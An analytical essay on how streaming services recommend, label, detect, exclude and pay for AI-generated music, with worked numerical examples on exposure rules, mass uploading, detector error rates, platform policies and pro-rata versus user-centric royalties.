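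Even with a small bonus, the rule protects listeners better than it protects musicians. Suppose a service gives Vera and two hundred similar guitarists equal turns because their music suits Ana equally well. If an uploader adds 1,800 generated guitar tracks that suit her just as well, he gets about 90% of the turns. Ana's recommendations are no worse, but the guitarists lose most of the exposure the policy was meant to give them.

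The categories that a service wants to promote can also shift. Mostra, the Spotify experiment described earlier, could define emerging artists as the middle half by popularity. Among 100 artists, that means those ranked 26th to 75th. If 100 artist profiles with no plays are added, the middle half runs from 51st to 150th, so it gains fifty of the new profiles and loses the artists ranked 26th to 50th. Every new profile would also count as a discovery, because no listener has played it.

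The rule of listener satisfaction alone gives the same result until a generated track suits listeners better than Iris does, at which point that track takes all 100 plays. But the service has to estimate match values, and more tracks give it more chances to be wrong. Suppose the true match value of every generated track is 0.6 and the estimates have a standard error of 0.1. The chance that at least one track appears to beat Iris is about 1% with ten tracks and about 74% with a thousand. A cautious recommender would therefore pull its estimates for tracks with little data towards the average.

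### One uploader or ten creators

Suppose ten beginners each upload one song with a match value of 0.6. If the uploader spreads his ten tracks over ten profiles, the recommender receives the same data in both cases. A rule that uses only listening data therefore can't give the beginners ten claims and the uploader one. The service has to decide who counts as one creator before it applies the rule, and that requires information about the people behind the profiles.

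The answer matters for every rule that gives creators exposure for their own sake. Floors, equal shares, proportional exposure, the Nash product and a concave sum with a large bonus all depend heavily on it. Sorting by match value doesn't depend on it.

The problem existed before generators, since a musician could always release songs under several names, but making the songs took work. Suppose an uploader faces three other creators under equal shares. With $k$ profiles he gets $100k/(3+k)$ plays, and one more profile adds

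$$\frac{300}{(3+k)(4+k)}.$$

If making a track costs as much as one play earns, he stops at 14 profiles, which get 82% of the plays. If the cost falls to a hundredth of that, he stops at 170 profiles, which get 98%.

Publishing already has examples of such behaviour. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions an author known as Coral Hart, who reportedly released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies. The study counts author names, so it probably understates how much the most prolific people produce. Upload limits help only a little. Krass's *AI-Assisted Writing* describes a man with 445 ChatGPT-written books on Amazon who tries to add ten a week, the most the company allows, which would be 520 a year.

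If the service counts each uploader as one creator, it must also choose how to combine the match values of his tracks. If it adds them up, ten tracks count as much as ten creators with one track each. If it uses the average or the best track, he gains by splitting his tracks among invented names. Using the average or the best track is better if the service can check identities, because it removes most of the reward for uploading more tracks.

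Such checks would affect honest musicians too. Someone may record folk songs under her own name and techno under another, and a band member may have a solo project. Counting people would give each of them one claim and let them keep as many artist names as they like. Bands and labels are harder to count. A label with forty acts shouldn't count as one creator just because it delivers all their music from one account.

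### Models in which anyone can switch to a generator

Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, ask when human and AI creators can coexist. In their model, people compete for an audience by producing a "body of content", a single number that combines quality and quantity. A generator learns from everything people make. If human work totals $s$, the generator's body of content is

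$$g(s)=\alpha s^{\beta},\qquad 0\le\beta\le1,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how well it uses the data. If $k$ people switch to the generator, which costs them nothing, a person who makes $x$ by hand gets a share

$$\frac{x}{s+k\,g(s)}$$

of the audience. Under certain conditions, the model has an equilibrium in which the least efficient creators switch and the most efficient continue by hand. More people switch as the generator improves or as the number of creators grows faster than the audience, until only a few very efficient people still work by hand. In simulations with a strong generator, those few did better on average than before, because many of their human competitors had left.

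Coexistence thus means that human work survives, though most human creators may not. The result also depends on counting each person who switches only once. Suppose human work totals 10 and two people have switched to the generator, each adding a body of content of 3. Human work gets 10/16 of the audience, or 63%. If each of the two could open a hundred profiles with the same strength, human work's share would fall below 2%, even before anyone reacted by working less.

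The proof also fits music less well than the general idea does, because it assumes that either the audience grows with the amount of human work or the generator improves nearly in proportion to that work. If total listening time is fixed, the condition requires $\beta=1$, meaning that doubling human work exactly doubles the generator's strength. If the condition fails, an equilibrium may still exist, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one.

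Sharing work through a generator can also make competition unstable. In *Content Creation with Spillovers* (Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2026), one creator's effort improves what others can make with AI. A creator who expects to benefit from others' work may put in less effort, which gives the others less to build on. The paper proves that giving all attention to the best work, or dividing it in proportion to quality, can leave creators with no stable set of choices. A stable outcome always exists if the platform assigns each creator a maximum share in advance and gives her more of it as her work improves. For example, if Iris has a maximum of 40 plays and a quality of 0.9, she gets 36. New profiles can't dilute her share, but someone has to decide which creators get one. Finding the best shares is also computationally hard.

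*Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) presents another model, in which creators can keep their work out of a generator that the platform runs. The platform pays a fraction $\rho$ of the generator's revenue to creators who share their work. If nobody else shares, a creator gains by sharing only when $\rho$ is larger than her portion of all human work. One of ten equal creators would agree at just over 10%, while a star who makes 60% of human work would need more than 60%. Each creator who shares makes the generator a stronger competitor, which lowers the fraction the others will accept. A small offer can therefore lead everyone to share, even if they would all have been better off refusing together. The model is relevant to opt-in licensing deals, but it assumes that audiences come to the platform for human work.

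### What free generation supplies too much of

Generators produce some kinds of music better than others. *Bias Beyond Borders* (Solak, Grötschla and colleagues, 2025) compared real recordings with about 73,000 tracks made by four commercial generators from descriptions of artists from 79 countries. The generated tracks differed most from the real recordings for Africa and for southern and western Asia. For five of six difficult regional genres, one generator, Mureka, produced music closer to real pop and rock than to the genre requested. Newer generators may do better than the 2025 versions tested, but the results suggest that asking for a neglected style doesn't always produce it.

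Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, models what this does to supply. Each creator makes one item at most. She can make it by hand, at a cost, in the style she likes, or generate it for free in a style that the generator effectively picks at random. An item earns more when few others serve the same taste. With $p$ as the density of listeners with a given taste and $q$ as the density of items that serve it, the creator earns

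$$(1-\gamma)\left(\frac pq\right)^{a},$$

where $\gamma$ is the platform's share of revenue and $a$ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose half the listeners want mainstream music and half want regional music, but 90% of what the generator produces is mainstream. Let $a=1/2$, and let making a track by hand cost as much as a track earns when supply matches demand. In equilibrium, about 95% of tracks are generated, and 86% of all tracks are mainstream. Listeners' positive responses are 8% below the best possible level. Regional musicians earn more per track because they have little competition, but there are too few of them.

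The proposed remedy is a flat payment to every track whose revenue reaches a threshold. Only tracks that serve neglected tastes earn enough to qualify, so the platform doesn't need to detect which tracks are generated. In the example, a payment worth about 41% of what a track earns under balanced supply would raise the regional share from 14% to 22%. The payment would also halve the loss of positive responses, to about 4%, although 86% of tracks would still be generated.

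Chaimanowong argues that such payments can also raise the platform's profit. In this example, they do so only if the platform keeps more than about 64% of revenue. At 40%, which is within the range Chaimanowong gives for major platforms, the payment described above would lower profit by about 11%. The service would then need another reason, such as fairness, to support regional music.

The limit of one item per creator matters here too. An uploader who generates 1,000 tracks for free would get about 100 regional ones by chance, all of which could qualify for the payment. Paying by revenue avoids rewarding tracks that nobody plays, but it doesn't solve the identity problem.

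### When a platform can't try everything

A recommender learns whether people like a new item by showing it to some of them. *After One-Click Video* (Zou and Xu, 2026) simulates what happens to this process when the number of new items grows. It studies free video platforms funded by advertising, which typically show a new video to a small audience and promote it to larger ones if it does well.

If the platform has $B$ trial views a day and $N$ new videos, each video gets $B/N$ views. With ten times as many videos, the platform can either give each one a tenth as many trial views, which makes the results noisier, or spend ten times as much of its viewers' time on untested videos.

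Even accurate trials fail when good tracks become rare enough, because nearly all the tracks that pass are mediocre. Suppose 90% of good tracks and 10% of mediocre ones pass. If 50 of 1,000 new tracks are good, 45 good and 95 mediocre tracks pass, so about a third of those that pass are good. If 50 of 100,000 are good, 45 good and 9,995 mediocre tracks pass, so about 0.4% of those that pass are good.

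Zou and Xu's simulation has three rounds of trials with fixed numbers of views, and 5% of new videos are good at the start. Up to three times the original output, almost all the videos that reach the top are good. At ten times, about 12% are good if only mediocre output has grown. Even if good output grows at the same rate, only about 10% of the top videos are good at a hundred times the original output. In a longer simulation that adds viewers, advertisers and creators who can leave, the platform starts to fail once output rises three- to fivefold, and both viewer numbers and advertising revenue decline.

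That threshold, the output at which most of the top videos are no longer good, comes from invented parameters. When Zou and Xu halved or doubled the parameters one at a time, it ranged from about three to forty times the original output. Changing three parameters in the platform's favour moved it to between fifty and nearly two hundred times. But when the added videos were designed to do well in trials, only about 7% of the top videos were good at three times the original output.

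Zou and Xu exclude subscription services, and a music recommender can judge a track by its sound and the artist's earlier releases before anyone hears it. Supply has also grown less in music. Deezer's figures imply that daily new tracks less than doubled, from about 100,000 in January 2025 to 180,000 in June 2026. The simulation is therefore poor evidence that music services are close to failing. But listening time limits how many unknown tracks these services can test, so unknown musicians get fewer trials when generated tracks compete for them.

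### More tracks can mean more hits

More supply can also help listeners, especially when nobody can predict what they will like. Aguiar and Waldfogel make this case for recorded music in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (2018). The number of new music products tripled between 2000 and 2008 as digital technology made recording and distribution cheaper, according to an earlier version of their paper.

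Suppose labels used to release 1,000 of every 3,000 albums offered to them, and three of the 3,000 would become favourites if released. If the labels could recognize those three, they would already release all of them, and releasing the other 2,000 albums would add only a little variety. If the labels could only guess, they would release one of the three on average, so releasing everything would triple the number of favourites.

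Aguiar and Waldfogel estimate that tripling the choice of music benefits consumers far more when success is as hard to predict as it really is than it would if labels could foresee it. They put the benefit at more than fifteen times as large in the 2015 version of their paper and perhaps more than ten times in the 2016 version, but in the published abstract they say only that it is substantially larger. The estimates are for music made by people, and they apply to generated tracks only if those tracks vary enough in quality to include some favourites.

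Listeners can gain or lose from the same new tracks, depending on how well the recommender's rule picks out the favourites. Suppose one of the uploader's ten tracks has a match value of 0.96 and the other nine have 0.56, so the average is still 0.6. Sorting by match value raises the number of satisfied plays from 90 to 96. Proportional exposure, counted by track, gives the new favourite only 12 plays, and the number of satisfied plays still falls from 77 to 66.

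### What happened to books and images

Books are a useful test because language models made them much easier to write. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) studied e-books on Amazon, where monthly releases rose from about 100,000 to more than 300,000 between 2022 and late 2025. They measured quality mainly by how many readers had rated a book, adjusted for the book's age. Average quality fell, but within each category and month, the top 100 releases were about as good as before and the next thousand were better.

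Simple statistics can produce this pattern. If quality follows a normal distribution and the number of books rises from 1,000 to 3,000, the 100th-best book improves unless average quality falls by more than about 0.55 standard deviations. The best book improves only if the fall is smaller than about 0.31. More entries therefore help the middle of the list more reliably than the top.

Estimates of how much AI books benefit readers have shrunk. In January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that consumer surplus, the value that readers get beyond what they pay, could eventually rise by a quarter to a half. In May, NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) gave a rise of roughly 5%, or 10% if releases stayed at their peak rate. If quality had fallen without any increase in the number of books, surplus would have dropped by 13%. Another revision estimated a gain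 of 7% for 2025, and according to the latest abstract, AI books raised surplus "only modestly". A small gain now looks like the best estimate. The book market also shows that output can triple without the market collapsing, though Amazon doesn't choose books through the trials that Zou and Xu simulate.

Authors may still lose income. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran AI detection on the full text of 14,419 genre novels, nearly all self-published, released between January 2023 and March 2026. Novels with more than a quarter AI text made up 20% of the sample and 12% of sales. Among novels with no detected AI text, revenue per selling book in the first three months was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in seven of eight genres. Revenue rose by 35% in the eighth, fantasy and horror, where AI text arrived last and was least common.

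That is reasonable evidence of dilution, but it doesn't establish how much of the fall AI caused. Authors who still avoided AI in 2025 may have differed from those who wrote in 2023, and revenue per book rose in 2024 before it fell. The 38-fold growth in the number of released books in the sample is also partly an artefact of starting the count in early 2023, since steady releases over thirteen quarters would alone have produced a 13-fold rise.

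The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Readers can gain a little from wider choice while each author sells less, just as $S$ can rise while $E_c$ falls for most creators. The studies differ more over established authors. Reimers and Waldfogel say in a revised abstract that AI has not displaced authors who were active before language models. That claim could be true of the number of books these authors release, even if each book earns less.

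In a third case, an image marketplace, Goldberg and Lam (2025) found that generative AI crowded out the production of other images, while the entry of firms using AI increased the quality and variety of what people bought.

Deezer's listening figures imply that other music has so far lost no more than 3% of its plays to detected generated tracks, even if every stream of those tracks replaced a play of other music. The loss could be much larger on a service that, unlike Deezer, recommends such tracks.

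## Deciding which generated tracks may be recommended

Streaming services now decide whether a generated track may compete for plays at all, before their recommenders divide those plays. Let $A_u$ be the set of tracks that a service is willing to offer listener $u$. The recommender still maximizes $F$, but under the condition

$$\pi_u(i)=0\ \text{ for every track } i \text{ outside } A_u.$$

The options, from mildest to most severe, differ in whose $A_u$ contains generated tracks.

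| Option | Who may get generated tracks in recommendations | Can listeners still search for them? |
|---|---|---|
| No distinction | Everyone | Yes |
| Label | Everyone, with a notice | Yes |
| Opt-out | Everyone who hasn't switched them off | Depends on the switch |
| Exclusion by default | Nobody, or only people who sought out the artist | Yes |
| Removal | Nobody | No |

An opt-out and an exclusion by default can offer the same choice but have very different effects, because many people never change a setting. Wendel cites a 2025 Deezer survey in which 45% of streaming users wanted to filter out generated music; in the 2026 survey, the share was 41%. If a quarter of those users found and used the opt-out, about 90% of listeners would still get generated tracks. Under exclusion by default, the majority who didn't ask for a filter would get no generated tracks unless they looked for them.

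### What the services do

These were the main rules in the first week of December 2026:

| Service | What the rule depends on | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Music | The label or distributor declares AI use | A tag |
| YouTube | AI played a significant role; separately, low quality | A label; less reach in recommendations |
| Spotify | The profile shows a lifelike person who doesn't exist | A badge; no recommendations by default |
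| Deezer | A detector finds the recording wholly generated | A label; no recommendations |
| Tidal | Tidal identifies the recording as wholly generated | A label and an off switch; removal from 9 December |
| Bandcamp | AI made all or a substantial part of the music | A ban |

Apple Music's tags, introduced in March 2026, cover music, lyrics and artwork. They rely on labels and distributors to declare generated content, as Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to label AI artists with new ‘AI Persona’ badge* explains, although Apple has its own detection models.

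YouTube labels songs on YouTube Music and limits how widely it recommends low-quality generated music. Flynn (2026, *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*) reports that YouTube won't ban such music, because a site built on users' uploads is reluctant to exclude whole categories that might find an audience. Its parent company, Google, also makes a music generator, Lyria. On 4 December YouTube announced a tool that finds AI imitations of a participating artist's singing voice. The artist can then ask for removal or leave the imitation up (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*).

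Spotify's main rule applies to the artist's profile rather than the recording. Since mid-September, Spotify has put an "AI Persona" badge on profiles whose name and pictures appear to represent a photorealistic, AI-generated identity. It keeps these artists' music out of editorial and algorithmic recommendations, with exceptions such as when a listener follows the artist, but people can still search for it. The policy followed cases such as The Velvet Sundown, an AI project posing as a band. Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* reports that the project gained millions of streams within weeks in 2025 and appeared in Spotify's own Discover Weekly playlists.

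Spotify based its rule on the artist's identity partly because identity is easier to establish than how a song was made. Carman (2026) points out in *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI* that much of the music on these profiles is probably generated too, so the rule indirectly catches many generated tracks. Spotify also tries to keep spam and "low-effort" content out of recommendations, whoever made it.

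Deezer has labelled generated music since June 2025, and the label now appears on over 14 million albums, according to Wendel. In October 2026 it announced a switch that will also hide generated tracks, albums and artists from a listener's search results, and promised to release it before the end of the year. Deezer says deleting generated music would need careful consideration.

Tidal, a smaller service owned by the payments company Block, went further within months. In June its editor-in-chief explained a new labelling policy by saying that many subscribers didn't want to be prompted to play wholly generated music (The Next Web, 2026). Tidal's *AI Policy* gave listeners a switch that stops labelled recordings from playing and removes them from personal recommendations. In November the company decided that this wasn't enough. *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* (Giella, 2026) reports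 that Tidal will reject wholly generated tracks from 9 December and forbid distributors to deliver them. The company also plans to delete 29 million songs by the new year, though AI-assisted tracks may stay.

Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, was stricter from the start. In January it banned music made "wholly or in substantial part by AI", as Hot Press' *Bandcamp bans AI-generated music* (2026) reported. Accounts conflict on the policy of Qobuz, a French service for high-quality audio. The Fader's *Tidal cracked down on AI music* (2026) reports that Qobuz prohibits wholly generated music, whereas Music Business Worldwide and Giella report that it labels such music, and Giella adds that it excludes it from recommendations. Amazon Music has systems against deception, spam and impersonation but no other explicit rule for AI music.

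### One uploader under each rule

Suppose Ruth types a description into a song generator, uploads the result unchanged, and uses her own name and photograph. Deezer would detect that the song was generated and keep it out of recommendations, though people could still find it by searching. Tidal would remove it. YouTube would label it and could still recommend it, unless it judged the song low quality. Apple Music's treatment of the song would depend on what her distributor declared. Spotify would have no reason to give her the badge, because the person on the profile exists.

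Small changes to what Ruth does have large effects under some rules and none under others.

| Track | Deezer | Spotify's badge rule | Tidal from 9 December | Bandcamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated song, Ruth's own name and photo | Not recommended | No badge | Removed | Banned |
| Same song, lifelike invented singer | Not recommended | Badge, not recommended by default | Removed | Banned |
| Same song, cartoon cat as the artist | Not recommended | Probably no badge | Removed | Banned |
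| Human band's recording, lifelike invented singer | Recommended | Badge, not recommended by default | Kept | Kept |
| Ruth sings over a generated backing | Probably recommended | No badge | Kept | Probably banned |

The cartoon cat shows how easily an uploader can avoid Spotify's badge. Spotify's spam filter might still catch the song, but that filter is a separate test of effort or quality. The members of the human band, by contrast, play every note but lose recommendations because they use a face that listeners might mistake for a real person's. Withholding recommendations from them makes sense if the aim is honesty about who the artist is, but it doesn't protect musicians from generated music.

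A rule about recordings would also treat Telisha Jones, the poet behind Xania Monet, the same way as Ruth. Under Spotify's rule, how Jones is treated would depend on the pictures.

### How detectors work and fail

Engineers train a detector on recordings known to be generated and others known to be made by people. The detector learns to recognize faint patterns that generators leave in the audio, many of them inaudible. It therefore recognizes the output of generators it was trained on better than AI music in general. Wendel writes that Deezer's detector covers the most prolific generators, such as Suno and Udio, and that the company can add others if it has examples of their output. Deezer also reports progress on detecting music from generators that were not in the training data.

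New versions of a generator can leave different traces. Deezer acknowledges that uploaders can also erase the traces with tools made for the purpose. The uploaders most willing to do this are presumably those with the most plays to gain, so the tracks a detector misses may matter out of proportion to their number.

Even if a service excludes the generated tracks it detects, the few it misses can take a large share of plays under some rules for dividing them. Suppose someone uploads 1,000 generated tracks under 1,000 names and the detector misses two, the rate Deezer states. If those two names share plays equally with Iris, Jonas and Kim, the generated tracks get 40 of every 100 plays.

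AI-assisted tracks are difficult to classify because the traces of generation may cover only part of the recording. A singer might use a generator for the drums, or clean up a noisy vocal with AI, so a detector needs a threshold for how much is too much. Tidal says on its policy page that it acts only on wholly generated recordings, to avoid false positives, and that it will extend its rules to "substantially" generated ones as detection improves. It accepts that a track that is 99% generated may go unlabelled, so Ruth could avoid the rule by adding a tambourine part to a generated track. Bandcamp's test closes this loophole, but somebody must judge what counts as a substantial part, and Bandcamp encourages users to report tracks for review.

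### How often a flag is wrong

Let $b$ be the share of checked tracks that are generated, $d$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of human-made tracks that it wrongly flags. The chance that a flagged track is in fact human-made is

$$\frac{(1-b)f}{(1-b)f+bd}.$$

Deezer puts $d$ at about 0.998 and $f$ below 1 in 10,000. The table keeps $d$ fixed and shows results for that false-flag rate and two higher ones. The generated shares in the middle two rows are invented.

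| Tracks checked | Generated share | $f$ = 1 in 10,000 | $f$ = 1 in 1,000 | $f$ = 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New uploads | 50% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Older catalogue with a few generated tracks | 1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| Bands with long touring histories | 0.01% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| Recordings released before song generators existed | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The same detector's flags can be almost always right for new uploads and wrong half the time for touring bands. A service should therefore check other information, such as release dates and concert listings, before acting on a flag. It could skip running the detector on the oldest recordings.

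Even rare errors affect many people. Deezer receives roughly 90,000 tracks a day that its detector doesn't flag, and nearly all of them are presumably human-made. At that volume, an error rate of one in 10,000 would wrongly exclude about nine tracks a day, or 3,300 a year. A rate of one in 1,000 would exclude about 33,000 a year. Deezer's stated rate is an upper limit, so the true rate could be lower, but the company measured it itself.

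The errors probably don't fall evenly on musicians either. If errors were independent, a musician with 12 songs would have about a 0.1% chance of at least one false flag. But if her microphone or mastering software leaves traces like a generator's, the detector may flag all 12, and she would disappear from recommendations.

How sure a service should be depends on what it does next. Let $p$ be the chance that the track is generated, $h$ the benefit of excluding a generated track and $m$ the harm of excluding a human-made one. Exclusion is worthwhile when

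$$p\,h>(1-p)\,m,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{m}{h+m}.$$

If wrongly excluding a musician is 99 times as bad as letting a generated track through, the service needs to be more than 99% sure that a track is generated before excluding it. Wrongly labeling a track as generated does less damage than wrongly excluding it, so the service can label tracks on weaker evidence.

### Appeals and honest disclosure

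Spotify notifies artists before or when it applies the badge, and they can then either appeal or disclose that the persona is artificial. According to The Next Web's *Spotify will badge AI artist profiles*, artists can choose the "AI Persona" version of the badge themselves, while Spotify assigns the "Likely AI Persona" version and only Spotify can remove it. A real person can presumably win an appeal by proving that she exists. Proving how she made a recording is harder, although she could provide the project files or separate recordings of each instrument.

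On its policy page, Tidal offers an appeal to people who "did not use AI to create the recording". That wording excludes AI-assisted musicians whose tracks Tidal mistakes for wholly generated ones, even though they have a good complaint. The exclusion mattered less when a mistake led to a label and lost royalties. With removal as the penalty, a mistake could take a musician off the service, so Tidal should let these musicians appeal too.

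Severe penalties for disclosure also discourage honesty. On Spotify, an uploader who discloses that a singer is invented immediately loses recommendations for that profile, but one who doesn't may keep them until Spotify reviews the profile. Spotify is starting with profiles above a certain audience size, so an uploader with 1,000 small profiles has little reason to disclose any of them. Apple's tags give uploaders less reason to hide that music is generated, as long as listeners don't avoid tagged music, but they depend entirely on suppliers telling the truth. To get reliable declarations, a service could penalize false ones much more severely than true ones, for instance by excluding everything the uploader releases.

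### Well-known AI artists without labels

On 7 December The Guardian published an investigation based on a leaked report from one of the three major record companies. According to Houghton's (2026) summary, *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers*, generated tracks with millions of plays were not labeled as AI on Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube, Deezer and Tidal. Some releases, including music by well-known AI acts such as Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue, were labeled on one service but not on another.

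When The Guardian showed the services examples, YouTube updated the tracks, and Apple asked the labels and distributors concerned to check their tracks and add tags. Tidal didn't reply. Deezer, which the leaked report rated the most consistent, expected a future update of its detector to catch the tracks it had missed.

Spotify told the newspaper that it doesn't promote AI-generated music in its algorithms or playlists, which is a broader commitment than the badge rule. It also said it labels AI personas only if listeners might mistake them for humans. Some of the examples presented themselves as human musicians but still had no badge when the article appeared. Spotify reviews profiles with large audiences first, so artists this popular should have been among the easiest to catch.

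The report is good evidence that the labels have serious gaps, especially since several services corrected or accepted individual cases. It can't provide an error rate, because a list of missed artists doesn't show how many the services labelled correctly. The record company behind it also competes with these acts for plays.

A service with good evidence that a release is generated could easily reduce this inconsistency by sharing that evidence with the others for review. The others shouldn't copy its verdict automatically, because a musician wrongly flagged by one detector would then disappear from every service at once.

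### What listeners can hear

Deezer's blind test, which used two generated songs and one human-made song, had a 97% failure rate. If success meant classifying all three songs correctly, the 3% success rate is far below what guessing would produce. Someone who flipped a coin for each song would succeed one time in eight, or 12.5%, and someone who knew that exactly one song was human-made would succeed one time in three by guessing.

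People must therefore have made similar mistakes, perhaps because one generated song sounded particularly human or the real one sounded artificial. A test of three songs can't show how often generated music in general would fool people. But it does show that 2025 generators could make songs that misled nearly everyone, and current generators are presumably at least as good.

It is less clear whether telling people that a track is generated changes how much they enjoy it. *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, the 2025 study mentioned earlier, found that attitudes towards AI influence how much people like a piece, so labels probably have an effect. To measure its size, a service could play the same generated track to two random groups and show the label to only one. It shouldn't tell either group beforehand that the test concerns AI, since that could make both suspicious.

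Suppose 80% of listeners who see no label finish a generated track, compared with 70% of those who see a label saying it is generated. The label may have prejudiced people against a song they would have enjoyed. Or they may care who is singing, in which case they learned something from the label that was relevant to whether they liked the song. The service can't tell which from completion rates alone. It would help to ask the people who saw the label whether they were glad to know, and the service could also check how many of them permanently turn off generated music.

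### Two reasons for treating generated tracks differently

The first justification is to prevent deception. The blind test supports it, because listeners who care about the difference can't reliably hear it. The natural remedy is a label, plus a switch for listeners who want to avoid generated music altogether. Labels help less when someone is driving or listening through a kitchen speaker, so the switch needs to apply to recommendations as well as to what appears on the screen.

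The need to prevent deception doesn't by itself justify excluding a clearly labeled track. Spotify gives a different reason for leaving AI personas out of recommendations, saying it wants to promote "authentic artists building careers in music". Its badge also doesn't prevent every kind of deception, since Ruth could let people believe that she is the singer.

European law requires much less. The labelling rules of the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Music Business Worldwide, anyone who deploys an AI system must label deepfakes, which the European Commission says include audio built to mimic a real artist's voice. This duty seems to fall mainly on the person who makes the imitation, and an invented voice that resembles nobody would apparently not be a deepfake. The duty therefore covers a fake Daddy Yankee song much more clearly than a song by The Velvet Sundown, and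 it doesn't determine which tracks a service may recommend.

The second justification is to protect artists, and labels may not be enough to do that. Suppose 100 listeners each play one song, either Vera's, with a match value of 0.8, or a generated one, with a match value of 0.85. A label lowers the generated song's match value to 0.5 for 40 of the listeners.

| Policy | Vera's plays | Uploader's plays | Satisfied plays |
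|---|---|---|---|
| Label, sort by match value | 40 | 60 | 83 |
| Exclusion | 100 | 0 | 80 |

Under exclusion, Vera gains 60 plays and listeners lose three satisfied plays, or 0.05 for each play she gains. In the weighted sum with $\log(x+10)$ and $\lambda=10$, her gain adds 7.9 and the listeners' loss subtracts 3, so exclusion raises the total. But if the uploader counts as a creator with the same claim as Vera, his loss of all 60 plays subtracts another 19.5, and exclusion lowers the total. The case for exclusion in this example therefore depends almost entirely on giving the uploader a weaker claim.

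Giving each track a weaker claim to be recommended is easy to defend when someone uploads thousands under invented names, but harder when the uploader is Jones, who has a few songs and something to say. A service that aims to protect artists also has no reason to treat Ruth better than an invented singer, because her generated song takes the same plays from Vera. It should check the recording, as Deezer and Tidal do, whereas a service worried about false identities should check the profile. Spotify's broader promise not to promote generated music suggests that it wants to do both.

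### Is exclusion protectionism?

If many people would enjoy a generated song, excluding it protects human musicians and their labels from competition by denying listeners music they would like. A country that kept out cheap foreign shoes to protect its own shoemakers would have to admit that shoes cost more, but a streaming service may present the same kind of policy as a benefit to listeners. Musicians and labels are also organized and already negotiate with the services, while the people who would have liked the excluded songs don't know what they missed.

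YouTube's stated reason for not banning AI music is similar to this objection. Diab, who runs its recorded music business, told Flynn that the company wants guardrails while "allowing potentially new things to grow". That view could be right even if it also suits Google's interest in selling Lyria.

Generated music gets few plays, which some defenders of exclusion take as evidence that listeners don't want it. Barmack (2026) notes in *Apple Music's Big AI Test* that it accounts for little of the listening on Apple Music, and Tidal says that 96% of generated songs get no plays. Neither fact settles the matter, because these tracks may have had little exposure, and new tracks by unknown humans also get few plays. Tidal's figure is also a poor argument for deletion, because only about 1.2 million of its 29 million generated songs were played and could have taken plays from musicians.

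A better reply is that a service can make only so many recommendations, however many tracks it can store. Testing an unknown track takes up some listener's time, and when most of a category comes from mass uploading, a service can reasonably decline to test all of it. This supports excluding tracks without an audience by default, but not a song that thousands of people have searched for and saved, since the service already has evidence that people want to hear it. Spotify's exception for followers partly addresses this, but it lets a persona's music reach only people who already know it. A service could instead let any labelled track become eligible for wider recommendation once enough real listeners have returned to it.

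Another reply is that generators trained on musicians' recordings without permission compete unfairly, even when listeners like the result, so protecting the musicians is more like giving them what they are owed than like protectionism. But none of the six services in the table applies a rule that separates licensed generators from unlicensed ones. The record industry's proposed rules for official charts come closer to doing so, since they require a recording to be lawfully made, "substantially human-made" and free of concerns about manipulated streams. A service that relied on this reply would have to find out which generator made each track, and would have less reason to exclude tracks from generators whose makers had paid for their training data.

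Excluding generated songs from recommendations also restricts listeners less than removing them. On Deezer and Spotify, listeners can still search for a generated song that the service doesn't recommend. If a service removes a song, listeners lose little as long as another service has it, but Tidal is encouraging its competitors to follow its example, and listeners would lose much more if they all did.

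The objection is strong against removing tracks, and against permanently excluding songs that people clearly like. It is much weaker against keeping large numbers of untested tracks out of recommendations, as long as musicians can appeal and listeners can opt in. To find out what listeners lose under its policy, a service could recommend labelled generated tracks to a small random group who haven't switched them off, ranking them like any others. If those listeners skipped the tracks and didn't come back to them, listeners would lose very little from exclusion. If they kept coming back, the service would have to justify exclusion by its benefit to musicians.

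## How royalties and the platform's own profit change the objective

Keeping a generated track out of recommendations leaves more plays for musicians, but how much those plays earn depends on how the service divides its royalty pool. This pool, which goes to artists and other rights holders, is usually around 70% of subscription revenue (Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, 2023, *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms*). A service should therefore choose its rule for dividing the pool and its recommender's objective together.

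### Two ways to divide the pool

Suppose a service has two subscribers who each pay 10 a month, of which 7 goes into the royalty pool. Ana plays artist A 10 times, and Ben plays generated background music 90 times.

Under pro-rata payment, the service divides the whole pool in proportion to plays. A has 10 of the 100 plays and gets 1.4, while the uploader of the background music gets 12.6. Under user-centric payment, the service divides each subscriber's 7 among the creators that subscriber played, so A gets Ana's 7 and the uploader gets Ben's 7.

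If subscriber $u$ plays creator $c$ a total of $t_{uc}$ times, and each of $n$ subscribers puts $b$ into the pool, the two payments are

$$R_c^{\text{pro-rata}}=nb\,\frac{\sum_u t_{uc}}{\sum_u\sum_k t_{uk}},\qquad R_c^{\text{user-centric}}=b\sum_u\frac{t_{uc}}{\sum_k t_{uk}}.$$

Most services pay pro-rata, though SoundCloud moved to user-centric payment in 2021.

User-centric payment protects artists' income from changes in what other people play, but makes it depend more on what the recommender shows their own fans. If Ben leaves his background music on overnight and plays 190 tracks instead of 90, A's pro-rata income halves to 0.7, even though Ana's listening hasn't changed. Under user-centric payment, A still gets 7. But if the recommender adds 10 generated tracks to Ana's listening, A's user-centric income falls from 7 to 3.5, while its pro-rata income falls only from 1.4 to about 1.3.

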